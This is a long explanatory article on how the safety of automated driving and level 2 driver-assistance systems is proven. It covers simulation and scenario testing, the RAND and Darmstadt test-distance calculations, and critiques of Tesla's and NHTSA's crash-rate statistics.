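A simulation gives the share of cut-ins that end in a crash, whereas a maker's acceptance criterion is a rate per hour or per kilometre. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, connect the two in six steps. They list the categories of scenario that the system will meet, count in road data how often each occurs per hour, and simulate the system's response. From this they calculate the expected number of harmful events, then the chance of injury in each, and finally combine the injuries with the exposure. For harmful events the core of the calculation is

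events per hour = sum over all categories of (encounters per hour × probability of harm per encounter).

At 60 km/h, one closing cut-in per 12.3 km is about 4.9 an hour. The accuracy chosen by Zhao and colleagues corresponds to about 41 crashes in ordinary simulation, which implies 6.7 crashes per million cut-ins. Together, these rates give one crash per 31,000 hours, or about 1.85 million km. American drivers have a police-reported rear-end collision of any kind once per 2.86 million km. The comparison is biased against the car, because the simulation counts every contact and has no driver to brake. The missing driver is a problem for testing driver assistance, which relies on a person to supervise the system. Most earlier methods left this person out, as de Gelder and colleagues point out, and a simulation that includes them needs a model of drivers' attention.

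The sum also leaves out any scenario type that nobody has found. If such a type makes up one scenario in 100,000 and always ends in a crash, it causes a crash every 100,000 km on average, at one scenario per kilometre. A sample of 50,000 scenarios has a 61% chance of missing it. If it does, the calculated crash rate will be far too low, however precisely the known types were simulated.

Some simulations are useful even though they don't estimate how often harm occurs. *Development, Testing, and Validation of ADAS L2/L3 Systems* (Ronchi, Annicchiarico and Capitani, 2025) describes a model of a lane-centring system built from track measurements and a simulated camera. On a road tilted sideways by 3 degrees, the simulated car drove more than 0.4 m from the centre of the lane. An engineer learns more from this result than from many uneventful kilometres. Estimating the risk, however, also requires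 knowing how often customers drive on such roads and how often the offset leads to harm.

### How many kilometres is a scenario worth?

There is no agreed way to convert simulated scenarios into road kilometres. The 364 simulated lane changes could count as 26 km, the distance the simulated car covered; about 4,500 km, the distance a driver would cover in real traffic to meet 364 closing cut-ins; or 73,000 km, the distance a fleet would need to cover in ordinary driving to estimate the conflict rate as accurately. Each figure is correct for its own purpose, but none is evidence about pedestrians, bends or false braking on an empty road.

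Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, tried to convert the test distance for highly automated cars into a number of scenarios. The result was about ten times the number they thought could be simulated. Such conversions depend on assumptions about the average length of a scenario and how often similar conditions recur, and they don't determine which scenarios to test.

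Coverage measures fill part of this gap. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose ways to measure how well a collection of scenarios covers the conditions for which a system is designed and the driving data from which the scenarios came. Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold at which coverage is sufficient. They also question the assumption that a system that passes at two neighbouring values of a parameter will pass between them, since research has shown that this does not generally hold. Beyond the difficulty of converting test results into kilometres, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that there is no common basis for comparing the test methods with one another.

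### The case for staying on the road

Scenario methods still depend on road driving, since the shares in Hauer's catalogue, the distribution of cut-ins and the encounters per hour all come from cars on public roads. This supports further road driving mainly for rare situations. With 174,000 recorded cut-ins, the frequency of cut-ins is known to within about half a per cent, and nobody has to measure it again for each new model. Measuring the frequency of a situation that arises once in a million kilometres still takes as much road driving as before.

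Their better argument is that simulation can miss sensor errors. An emergency brake often misfires because its sensors detect something that isn't there, and a simulator that supplies exact positions will never produce such an error. Engineers can add a sensor model, but it contains only the errors they have thought of or measured. Wet roads, dirt on the lens and reflections from a tunnel wall are hard to reproduce together. Writing the scenario can also be hard. In interviews by Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues for *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, many experts said that translating a condition they wanted to test into a scenario a computer can run was a problem.

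In *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, a dissertation that BMW funded, Wagner observes that doubts about validity had kept virtual tests out of safety testing. The dissertation proposes simulating real test drives, comparing the results with the real ones, and only then varying the scenario. Agreement with a real drive is good evidence that the simulation is valid for small variations of that drive. It is weaker evidence for a different road in different weather, where the sensors may fail in other ways.

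Betschinske and colleagues found that no alternative can fully replace road driving. They expect some dependence on it to remain even if scenario testing matures, because engineers check scenario coverage against recorded traffic. Test drivers do not have to drive all of those kilometres. Cars already on sale can record rare situations over a much longer distance than any test fleet, and if the next model keeps the same sensors, engineers can run its software on those recordings.

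## The 275-million-mile and 6.6-billion-kilometre calculations

Engineers who want to replace road testing often start by arguing that it would take too long, usually citing two calculations. The American research organisation RAND put the minimum at 275 million miles (442 million km), and Winner's group in Darmstadt arrived at 6.6 billion km for German motorways. Both calculations are for cars that drive without a supervising driver, and both count deaths or fatal accidents. Their formulas also apply to driver assistance, but the distances apply only to some claims about it.

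### RAND's three questions

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report of April 2016, took American drivers as the benchmark. In 2013 they drove about 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The police and other authorities recorded 77 injuries and 190 crashes over the same distance. The report asks how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show three different things, each with 95% confidence:

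| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

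The first row uses the zero-failure formula, 3.00/r, which Kalra and Paddock derive by treating each mile as a separate trial. Dividing 3.00 by rates of 1.09, 77 and 190 events per 100 million miles gives 275 million, 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles respectively. The American crash figures for 2024 still give 1.6 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough.

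In the second row, the relative uncertainty of the estimate depends only on the number of events. With x events, the 95% interval extends about 1.96/√x times the estimate on either side, so a precision of 20% requires 96 events. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths occur in 8.8 billion miles.

For the third row, let H be the human rate and λ the lower rate of the cars. The distance is

n = λ·((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²,

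where 1.645 stands for the 95% confidence and 0.842 for the 80% power. With H at 1.09 and λ at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, this is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. About 99 people would die during the test. Leaving out the 0.842 gives 5 billion miles, but a fleet that really is 20% safer then has only an even chance of proving it. The version that Kalra and Paddock (2016) later published in a transport journal repeats the 275 million, 8.8 billion and 5 billion miles.

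The formula relies on the normal distribution, which the report recommends only when more than 30 events are likely. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution gives about 13 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion. The error grows for larger improvements. For a fleet twice as safe as human drivers, the formula gives 1.1 billion miles and the exact calculation 1.8 billion. For improvements above about 74%, the formula gives less than 275 million miles, although no fleet can pass the test over a shorter distance. These errors don't weaken the report's conclusion, because the exact distances are longer.

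Small improvements are the hardest to prove. If the cars were 5% safer instead of 20%, the test would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also mention that regulators could set a lower standard and accept cars that are at most slightly worse than human drivers. By the same formula, if regulators accepted a death rate up to 20% higher, a fleet that was actually 20% safer could pass after 2.8 billion miles, a quarter of the original distance.

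Kalra and Paddock describe their figures as optimistic because they treat the rates for human drivers as exactly known. But the death rate changes over time (it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994), and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

The test fleets of the time had driven far less than these distances. Google's 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode by the end of 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. That many miles without a death shows only that the death rate is below 230 per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate. Fortune (2016), reporting on the study, quoted its warning that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. This is right for deaths but too pessimistic for crashes. Human drivers have about 19 reported crashes in 10 million miles, and a fleet that crashed half as often would have a 75% chance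 of proving that it was better.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

The Darmstadt group started from German statistics for 2012, when drivers covered 709 billion km and had 3,375 fatal accidents, or one per 210 million km. On motorways, there was one per 662 million km. The group multiplied the motorway figure by ten to get 6.62 billion km.

Wachenfeld derives the ten in two steps. The first gives the distance at 95% confidence for each number of accidents that the test allows. The second gives how much better than human drivers a car has to be for an even chance of passing. The motorway distances below multiply the first result by 662 million km:

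| Fatal accidents allowed | Multiple of the human distance between fatal accidents | Distance on German motorways | Safety needed for an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.0 billion km | 4.3 times human |
| 1 | 4.74 | 3.1 billion km | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.2 billion km | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 7.75 | 5.1 billion km | 2.1 times |
| 4 | 9.15 | 6.1 billion km | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 10.51 | 7.0 billion km | 1.9 times |

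The 6.6 billion km figure is rounded from the last row, which is for a car about twice as safe as human drivers in a test that allows five fatal accidents. At exactly ten times the distance human drivers cover per fatal accident, a car no safer than they are would pass 6.7% of the time instead of 5%, so the rounding slightly favours the maker. Wachenfeld repeated the calculation with 2013 figures for all German roads and got 2.3 billion km.

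The German figure is 15 times the American minimum for two reasons. Allowing five accidents instead of none makes the test 3.3 times longer. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from the benchmark, because fatal accidents on German motorways are much rarer per kilometre than deaths on all American roads. Wachenfeld finds it ironic that the safer the existing driving is, the longer the test has to be. From a statistical standpoint, makers should therefore introduce automation first where people drive worst, but engineers would rather start with traffic jams on motorways.

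### The approval trap

A carmaker may be able to build a car that drives more safely than people do, but can't afford to prove it before selling the car. This problem is called the *Freigabefalle*, or approval trap, a name older than either figure. Wachenfeld traces the idea to a 2009 handbook chapter by Winner and Wolf. Winner developed it further with colleagues in 2011 and 2013, and in another handbook chapter in 2015.

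The 2011 chapter by Winner and Weitzel, in Bruder and Winner's proceedings, already used the factor of ten. Its benchmark was the rate of serious accidents on German motorways, about one in 8 million km. A car with half that risk would need to drive ten times this distance to prove it, which they put at about 100 million km. The later figure of 6.6 billion km is 66 times as large, mainly because the group had changed from serious to fatal accidents. In 2011 they also expected the trap to get worse, since better driver assistance would make human driving safer and the benchmark stricter.

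Driver assistance had avoided the trap because its makers could rely on a licensed driver. Winner and Weitzel saw no equivalent for a car without a driver. They wanted a measure of driving skill for machines, similar to the Elo rating of chess players, and predicted that no autonomous vehicle would be approved for public roads until one existed. UN Regulation No 157 now lets authorities approve level 3 lane keeping systems without such a measure.

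Wachenfeld proposes selling the cars in limited numbers and raising the limit as their safety record grows. In a simulated introduction of a German motorway system about a third safer than the benchmark, proof of its safety came in the fourth year of use, and customers drove most of the distance. The pace of introduction depends on how many fatal accidents society tolerates in the meantime. Wachenfeld tried a limit of 39 fatal accidents, based on how much the yearly number on motorways normally varies, and the introduction went ahead almost normally for about nine years. With a limit of zero, fewer than 2,000 cars would be in use after 30 years.

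### What carries over to level 2

Kalra and Paddock calculated their distances for cars that drive themselves on every road and in all conditions. They add that the same statistical method works for any level of automation if the benchmark changes. For driver assistance, the distance needed depends on what the manufacturer wants to claim.

A maker can show that an emergency brake rarely activates falsely in far less than 275 million miles or 6.6 billion km. The American example for ISO 21448 uses 8.57 million km, about a fiftieth of RAND's minimum. The distance is shorter because false brakings are allowed to be far more frequent than deaths, and controllability can loosen the limit further. Test cars can also measure the rate of steering errors in a level 2 system within a reasonable distance, because the supervising driver corrects most of them and each error therefore carries only a small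 risk of death.

None of this shortens the distance if the maker claims that people die less often when they use the system. The test must then count deaths, which are just as rare with a supervising driver as without one. To show that a level 2 system reduces deaths by 20%, drivers have to cover the same 11 billion miles (or 13 billion, by the exact calculation) as the driverless cars RAND considered.

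The distance needed is probably longer, because the national death rate is a poor benchmark for a level 2 system. The system is on for only part of the driving, mostly on certain roads, and the cars are newer than average. A fair comparison needs similar cars on similar roads without the system, and their death rate is uncertain too. If both groups drive equally far, RAND's formula, extended to two groups, gives about 26 billion miles per group to show a 20% reduction in the death rate and 3.4 billion to show a 50% reduction.

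Customers can drive that far, since a million cars that each cover 10,000 miles a year with the system on reach 10 billion miles in one year. RAND called it impossible to prove safety before cars go on sale using test fleets of a hundred cars, which does not apply to a popular level 2 system already in use. For such a system, finding a comparable group is harder than accumulating miles, so published fleet crash rates need careful checking.

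### Counting crashes instead of deaths

The easiest way to shorten the distance is to count a more frequent event. By RAND's figures, reported crashes are 174 times as common as deaths, and injuries about 70 times as common. Each distance in the crash column is therefore 1/174 of the corresponding distance in the death column.

A few days after the RAND report, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the consultancy Adelard, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths (Bishop, 2016). He argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars would still have them. He estimated from RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars could drive that distance in a year,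 at 10,000 miles each.

The million miles falls between two of RAND's benchmarks. The cars must drive 1.6 million miles without a crash if the benchmark uses reported crashes, or 0.8 million if it uses an estimate that includes unreported ones (382 per 100 million miles). Human drivers would average about two reported crashes in a million miles. Google's fleet would have failed this test, with 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles.

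Thomas (2016) replied that the result would hold only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for the human drivers. Suppose a maker tests only on German motorways but uses the average for all German roads as its benchmark. The zero-failure distance is then 630 million km. A car that is only as safe as an ordinary motorway driver would have an average of 0.95 fatal accidents over that distance, and so would pass 39% of the time instead of 5%. Thomas's condition applies to crashes as well as deaths, and it is particularly hard to meet for level 2 systems because drivers often use them on motorways and switch them off when driving becomes difficult.

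Even when the conditions match, a system may reduce crashes without reducing deaths by a similar proportion. Bishop's argument about seat belts and airbags assumes that the mix of crashes stays the same, so that a system that halves crashes also roughly halves deaths. But an assistance system may prevent some kinds of crash and not others. Emergency braking mainly prevents rear-end collisions, which make up about 30% of American police-reported crashes but are much less deadly than average. About 0.14% of them are fatal, while crashes of all kinds cause roughly 0.57 deaths per 100. If a system prevented half of all rear-end collisions and nothing else, reported crashes would fall by 15% but deaths by only about 4%. By RAND's formula, it would take about 120 million miles to prove the fall in crashes and more than 300 billion to prove the fall in deaths.

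The two rates can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a level 2 system halves the number of minor crashes, but its drivers pay less attention and miss twice as many of the rare obstacles that kill at high speed. Total crashes would fall by almost half, because so few are fatal, but deaths would double. The system would still easily pass a test based on crashes. Similarly, the crash rate calculated from near misses in the American study of 100 cars was far too low.

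Counting only crashes with injuries or an airbag deployment is a reasonable compromise. It excludes the many minor crashes that are poor evidence about deaths, and still greatly shortens the distance needed. By RAND's formula, showing 20% fewer injuries takes 161 million miles, which customers of a successful level 2 system can drive in weeks or months. Fewer injuries would not prove that the system reduces deaths, but would make it more plausible, provided that the maker also shows which kinds of crash became rarer.

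### The figures in 2025 and 2026

The RAND paper is still a standard reference. In December 2025, Bruce Schneier's security newsletter pointed readers to the journal version, and Peter Bernard Ladkin, a system safety specialist, raised it again on the mailing list where Bishop and Thomas had discussed the figures nine years earlier. In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he asked for comments from members who had worked with such calculations for decades.

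Littlewood and Wright had already used the basic formula for nuclear software, and nobody disputes it. People disagree about whether the distances should affect any decision before a car goes on sale. The draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested that level 3 cars need only about as much road testing as level 2 cars. If so, these distances cannot be a condition for sale. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot projects, together with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, but they warned that some uncertainty would remain.

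The figures are useful as a quick check on the distances published for systems already in customers' cars. Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist was reported in January 2026 to have covered 15 million miles. At the average American rate, 0.16 deaths would be expected over that distance, so drivers with no assistance would have an 85% chance of covering it without a death. Li Auto's emergency brake has covered over a billion kilometres, more than twice RAND's 275 million miles. Drivers with the average American death rate would have had about seven deaths in that distance, enough to detect a very large change in the death rate but not a 20% one.

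## Tesla's crash rates per mile and the attempts to check them

Customers build up distance much faster than test fleets do. Tesla owners had driven 8.2 billion miles (13 billion km) with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, by February 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is about 30 times RAND's minimum of 275 million miles. FSD is a level 2 system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets as well as highways. Tesla's older level 2 system, Autopilot, is meant for highways.

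Tesla divides these miles by the number of crashes and publishes the result as evidence that FSD is safer than human drivers. With so many miles, chance has little effect on the comparison, which depends almost entirely on which crashes Tesla counts and which driving it measures FSD against.

### What Tesla counts

Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for Autopilot in 2018. Electrek (2025) reports that the company stopped for more than a year and then edited its older data. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. The same Tesla report put the American average at one crash per 702,000 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025).

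In November 2025 Tesla began publishing crash figures for FSD alone. Leaving out Autopilot made the comparison fairer, since Autopilot is used mostly on highways, where miles are the safest. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported that the first version listed 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles, or one per 5.1 million.

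Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence file the company compiled for European approval, defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once deploys. In a minor collision, no such restraint deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. The company reasons that this also covers crashes in which the driver takes over, or the system disengages, shortly before impact.

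The table shows Tesla's 2026 figures. The first row comes from Electrek and the others from Drive Tesla Canada.

| Group | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD active | 5.3 million | – |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Average American vehicle | 660,000 | 8.0 times |

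Active safety features include emergency braking and lane departure correction. The cars without them are mostly early Model S and Model X cars that never had them, so the third row mostly covers old Teslas, not newer ones with the features switched off.

FSD's advantage is 8.0 times in the last row and 2.4 times in the second row, which compares FSD with other Teslas that have modern safety features. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, because the same equipment records both groups, but its executives usually quote the comparison with the average vehicle.

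### The 40% fall that NHTSA announced

NHTSA made the first official attempt to measure Autopilot's effect on crash rates. In January 2017 it closed an investigation into Autopilot that followed a fatal crash in Florida, and announced that the crash rate of the Teslas it studied had dropped by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The rate counted crashes in which airbags deployed, over all driving before and after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on.

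The agency published neither the crash counts nor the miles. A statistics consultancy asked for them, sued, and received them 641 days after its request, as Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) recounts. The firm then sorted the cars by what Tesla had recorded about their mileage at installation. The rates are airbag crashes per million miles:

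| Mileage record | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Rate before | Crashes after | Miles after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 0.76 | 64 | 52.8 million | 1.21 |
| One reading before and a later one after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 1.59 | 45 | 63.2 million | 0.71 |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | none counted | – | 46 | 78.4 million | 0.59 |
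| No reading, so NHTSA assumed Autosteer was there from the start | 14,791 | 3 | none counted | – | 32 | 41.5 million | 0.77 |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 1.33 | 192 | 235.9 million | 0.81 |

The last row includes 135 cars with other gaps in their records. For eleven of them NHTSA's spreadsheet contained negative mileage.

The totals reproduce NHTSA's result, a 39% fall from 1.33 to 0.81. But the agency counted 18 crashes before installation in cars for which it counted no miles from that period. Most of these crashes were in the 14,260 cars of the third group, which had certainly driven some distance without Autosteer. Leaving out these 18 crashes lowers the rate before installation to 1.05 and shrinks the fall from 39% to 22%.

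The cars in the second group drove about 59 million miles between the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after it, and NHTSA assigned those miles to neither period. If all of them were driven before installation, the group's crash rate rose by about 60%. If half were, the rate fell by 30%, and if none were, it fell by 77%.

Only the first group has complete data, and its rate rose by 59%. With 32 and 64 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that rise is about 4% to 143%. Quality Control Systems also fitted a regression, in which Autosteer raised the odds of an airbag crash by a factor of 2.4. It also implied that cars were less likely to crash the further they drove, which the firm took as a possible sign that even these data are unreliable.

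There are also reasons to doubt the rise. Cars scrapped after a crash before Autosteer existed could not appear in the data, so the earlier crash rate may be too low. But Tesla introduced emergency braking and collision warnings during the earlier period, and these may explain some of the improvement NHTSA found. The data support neither a fall of 40% nor a rise of 59%. NHTSA called its own calculation "cursory" in 2018, and later told Autocar that it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest".

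### The shifting rate for manual driving

Tesla's figures for manual driving have changed too. Until early 2021 the company gave separate rates for driving with Autopilot, with active safety features only, and with neither. It then merged the last two groups, and in January 2023 it recalculated all earlier quarters in the new form. Tesla explained that it had found duplicate crashes, invalid mileage and events in which no restraint had deployed.

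Goodall (2023), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, compared the new figures with archived copies of the old ones. The Autopilot rate fell by only 3.6% on average, but the rate for manual driving ended up close to the old rate for cars with no active safety features. For the first quarter of 2021, in crashes per 100 million miles:

| Driving | Before the revision | After the revision |
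|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| Manual, with active safety features | 48.8 | merged |
| Manual, without active safety features | 102.2 | merged |
| All manual driving | – | 101.6 |

Before the revision, readers could see that cars on Autopilot crashed half as often as cars driven manually with the safety features on. Afterwards, cars on Autopilot seemed to crash just over a fifth as often as those driven manually.

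A merged rate of 101.6 would mean that Teslas drove about 99% of their manual miles without active safety features. But Teslas turn on emergency braking at every start, and a study of cars at service departments found that 93% of drivers left such systems on. In eight of the eleven quarters that Goodall could check, the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced, which a weighted average of the two cannot be. He suspected that Tesla had left out some crashes and miles with active safety features, but could not rule out that it had classified them in some other way.

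For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla's later evidence file gives a crash rate for manual driving about half that in its quarterly Autopilot report. The file lists 3,861 major collisions in 7.9 billion manual miles in North America, or one per 2.05 million miles, while the quarterly report gave one per 993,000 miles without Autopilot. Part of the difference may come from the region or the crash threshold. But if the file's figure is right, Autopilot's advantage that quarter was about 3 times, rather than the 6.4 times implied by the quarterly report.

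### Adjusting for roads and drivers

Even a consistent count favours a system that people use mostly on highways. Suppose that Autopilot makes no difference at all, and that every car has 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 0.6 on other roads. Each group drives 100 million miles:

| | Highway miles | Other miles | Crashes on highways | Crashes on other roads | Crashes per million miles |
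|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 95 million | 5 million | 19 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Manual | 40 million | 60 million | 8 | 36 | 0.44 |

In an invented example with two kinds of road, Autopilot appears to halve the crash rate although it is no safer on either, because Autopilot cars and manual drivers use different mixes of roads. To correct for this, a researcher calculates how many crashes the Autopilot cars would have had on the manual drivers' mix. This is easy with separate crash counts for each kind of road, but Tesla published only totals.

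The comparison then needs only the ratio between the crash risks on the two kinds of road. If other roads are three times as dangerous as highways, 5 million miles on them carry the risk of 15 million highway miles. The 22 Autopilot crashes therefore happened over the equivalent of 95 + 15 = 110 million highway miles, a rate of 0.2 per million. Manual drivers covered the equivalent of 40 + 180 = 220 million highway miles. At its rate, Autopilot would have had 44 crashes over that distance, the same number as the manual drivers.

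Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted the crash rates in Tesla's early reports for road type and driver age. He took the mix of roads from a study that recorded everyday driving in the same Tesla models, and the ages of drivers from surveys of owners. In Tesla's figures, cars with Autopilot had a 43% lower crash rate than cars with active safety features only. Adjusting for road type reduced the difference to 10%.

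Few owners of expensive cars are teenagers, so a comparison with the general public has to allow for age. Goodall found that doing so would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. He could not make the comparison itself, because Tesla's reports did not make clear how severe a crash had to be to count. His 10% figure also depends on how well one driving study represents the whole fleet, so it is better evidence that the 43% was too large than of Autopilot's real effect.

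### Road types in the FSD data

Tesla's evidence file now contains what Goodall lacked, at least for FSD. It lists major collisions and miles for four types of road in North America from January to October 2025:

| Road | FSD collisions | FSD miles | FSD rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 million | 0.118 | 0.213 | 63% | 46% |
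| Arterial | 29 | 201 million | 0.144 | 0.459 | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 million | 0.383 | 0.760 | 22% | 33% |
| Local | 49 | 82 million | 0.597 | 0.999 | 4% | 11% |

The manual rates are for Teslas with active safety features. (Arterials are main roads for through traffic, and urban collectors connect them with local streets.)

Across all roads, FSD had 0.200 major collisions per million miles, 61% fewer than the 0.507 for manual driving. If FSD had been used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, its rate would have been 0.262, which is 48% lower than the manual rate. This adjustment narrows the gap much less than in Goodall's study, because drivers already use FSD on every kind of road.

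This is the best evidence in Tesla's favour. It holds on all four types of road, and the counts are large enough to rule out chance. On urban collectors, the FSD rate also fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the manual rate hardly changed.

Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are associations, not proof of cause. Drivers may turn FSD off when a junction looks confusing or the sun is low. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the remaining FSD miles "easy miles" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

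Suppose that drivers never use FSD in the most dangerous fifth of their miles on each road, and that FSD has no effect on the crash rate in the rest. To explain the whole gap in crash rates, that fifth would have to be about 5.7 times as dangerous per mile as the other miles. Bad weather alone is unlikely to make it that dangerous, but weather is only one of several differences between miles driven with and without FSD.

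The manual group almost certainly includes much older cars than the FSD group. The FSD figures cover only Teslas with the company's recent Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group drove 25 billion miles in ten months, which matches Tesla's estimate for its entire fleet. People who pay for FSD may also drive differently from those who don't. A fairer comparison would use the same drivers in the same cars. Tesla has used this kind of control group in its study of lane changes, but not in its collision rates.

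### The average American vehicle

Traffic safety researchers have also criticized the comparison that Tesla's executives quote most often. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and in November Elon Musk showed shareholders a chart with 85% fewer crashes. Reuters asked 11 researchers to review the method, and ten of them considered it misleading marketing (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2026).

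The researchers mainly objected that Tesla compares different kinds of crashes. For its own cars, it counts crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deploys. For the American average, it divides the miles driven by all vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes from which a passenger car had to be towed. A car with a broken wheel needs towing even though its airbags may not have deployed.

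Tesla says on its website that it chose the federal database of towed cars for comparison because it is closest in severity to Tesla's own count. Another federal database covers all kinds of police-reported crashes, most of them without injuries, and a third covers only fatal ones. Tesla adds that many crashes never reach the police, which would make the published American rate too low. That is a fair point about minor crashes, but probably less so about those that deploy airbags.

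However, the database of towed cars also records whether airbags deployed. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes for both Teslas and the average vehicle. Teslas with driver assistance went about three times as far between these crashes as the average vehicle, not ten times. Two other researchers checked the calculation. Benedetti warned that the result did not mean FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws.

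If the same correction applies to the 2026 figures, the average American vehicle has an airbag crash about once per 2 million miles, rather than once per 660,000. A manually driven Tesla with active safety features has one per 2.2 million miles. These Teslas would therefore have airbag crashes almost as often as the average vehicle, although they are much newer.

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, according to data Reuters obtained from S&P Global Mobility. Newer cars of any make are more likely to have emergency braking and blind spot warnings. Koopman compared Tesla's claim to boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber.

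Tesla addresses the age problem with a group of its old cars that lack active safety features, which it presents as a stand-in for the average vehicle. After the correction for crash type, these cars crash more than twice as often as the average vehicle, although the uncorrected rates in the table above are reasonably close, at one crash per 855,000 miles for the old Teslas and one per 660,000 for the average vehicle. Either Benedetti's factor does not apply to this comparison, or the old Teslas are a poor stand-in.

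Tesla also publishes a separate American average for highways. The federal data do not divide roads in the same way, so the company split the national rate in the proportions it found among its own manual drivers. The highway figure therefore contains no independent information about how often other cars crash on highways.

Tesla's largest extrapolation is its claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. That would be roughly 80% of the about 40,000 deaths on American roads each year. The researchers told Reuters that the estimate assumes that a Tesla with FSD replaces every vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, and is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. It also assumes that deaths fall as steeply as airbag crashes do, which is doubtful given the example of emergency braking.

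Tesla did not reply to Reuters' detailed questions. It had sent the Dutch vehicle authority a link to its safety report when it applied for approval, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026).

### Crashes that may be missing

Reuters and Koopman also criticise the five-second window. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report a crash if the system was active within 30 seconds of it. If a driver takes over from FSD in a confusing situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

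The effect depends on how many crashes happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD disengaged. Tesla would have to reclassify about 340 major collisions from manual driving to FSD to cancel FSD's road-adjusted advantage. That is nearly as many as the 382 it counted from January to October 2025.

NHTSA's reports allow a rough check. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 950 Tesla driver assistance crashes with deployed airbags from January to September 2026. Its growth rates imply about 350 in the same months of 2025. Tesla's own file has 322 major collisions with FSD for those months of 2025, so the longer window seems to add few crashes. But the reports to NHTSA should also include crashes with Autopilot and with older FSD computers, so a difference of only 28 is suspiciously small. Koopman notes that NHTSA is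 investigating Tesla's crash reporting, and if some reports are missing, this check proves little.

The worst crashes may be missing from the counts for both FSD and manual driving. A Tesla sends its crash data over a mobile connection, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes after which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. This would favour FSD only if a larger share of FSD crashes than of manual crashes were that severe.

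Tesla publishes no death rate. According to Koopman, it argues that the automatic reports do not show whether anybody died. He replies that Tesla has to report deaths to NHTSA anyway, and could also use lawsuits and records from its own insurance business. Journalists have tried to make up for the missing figure by tracing individual cases, as Lambert did in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026).

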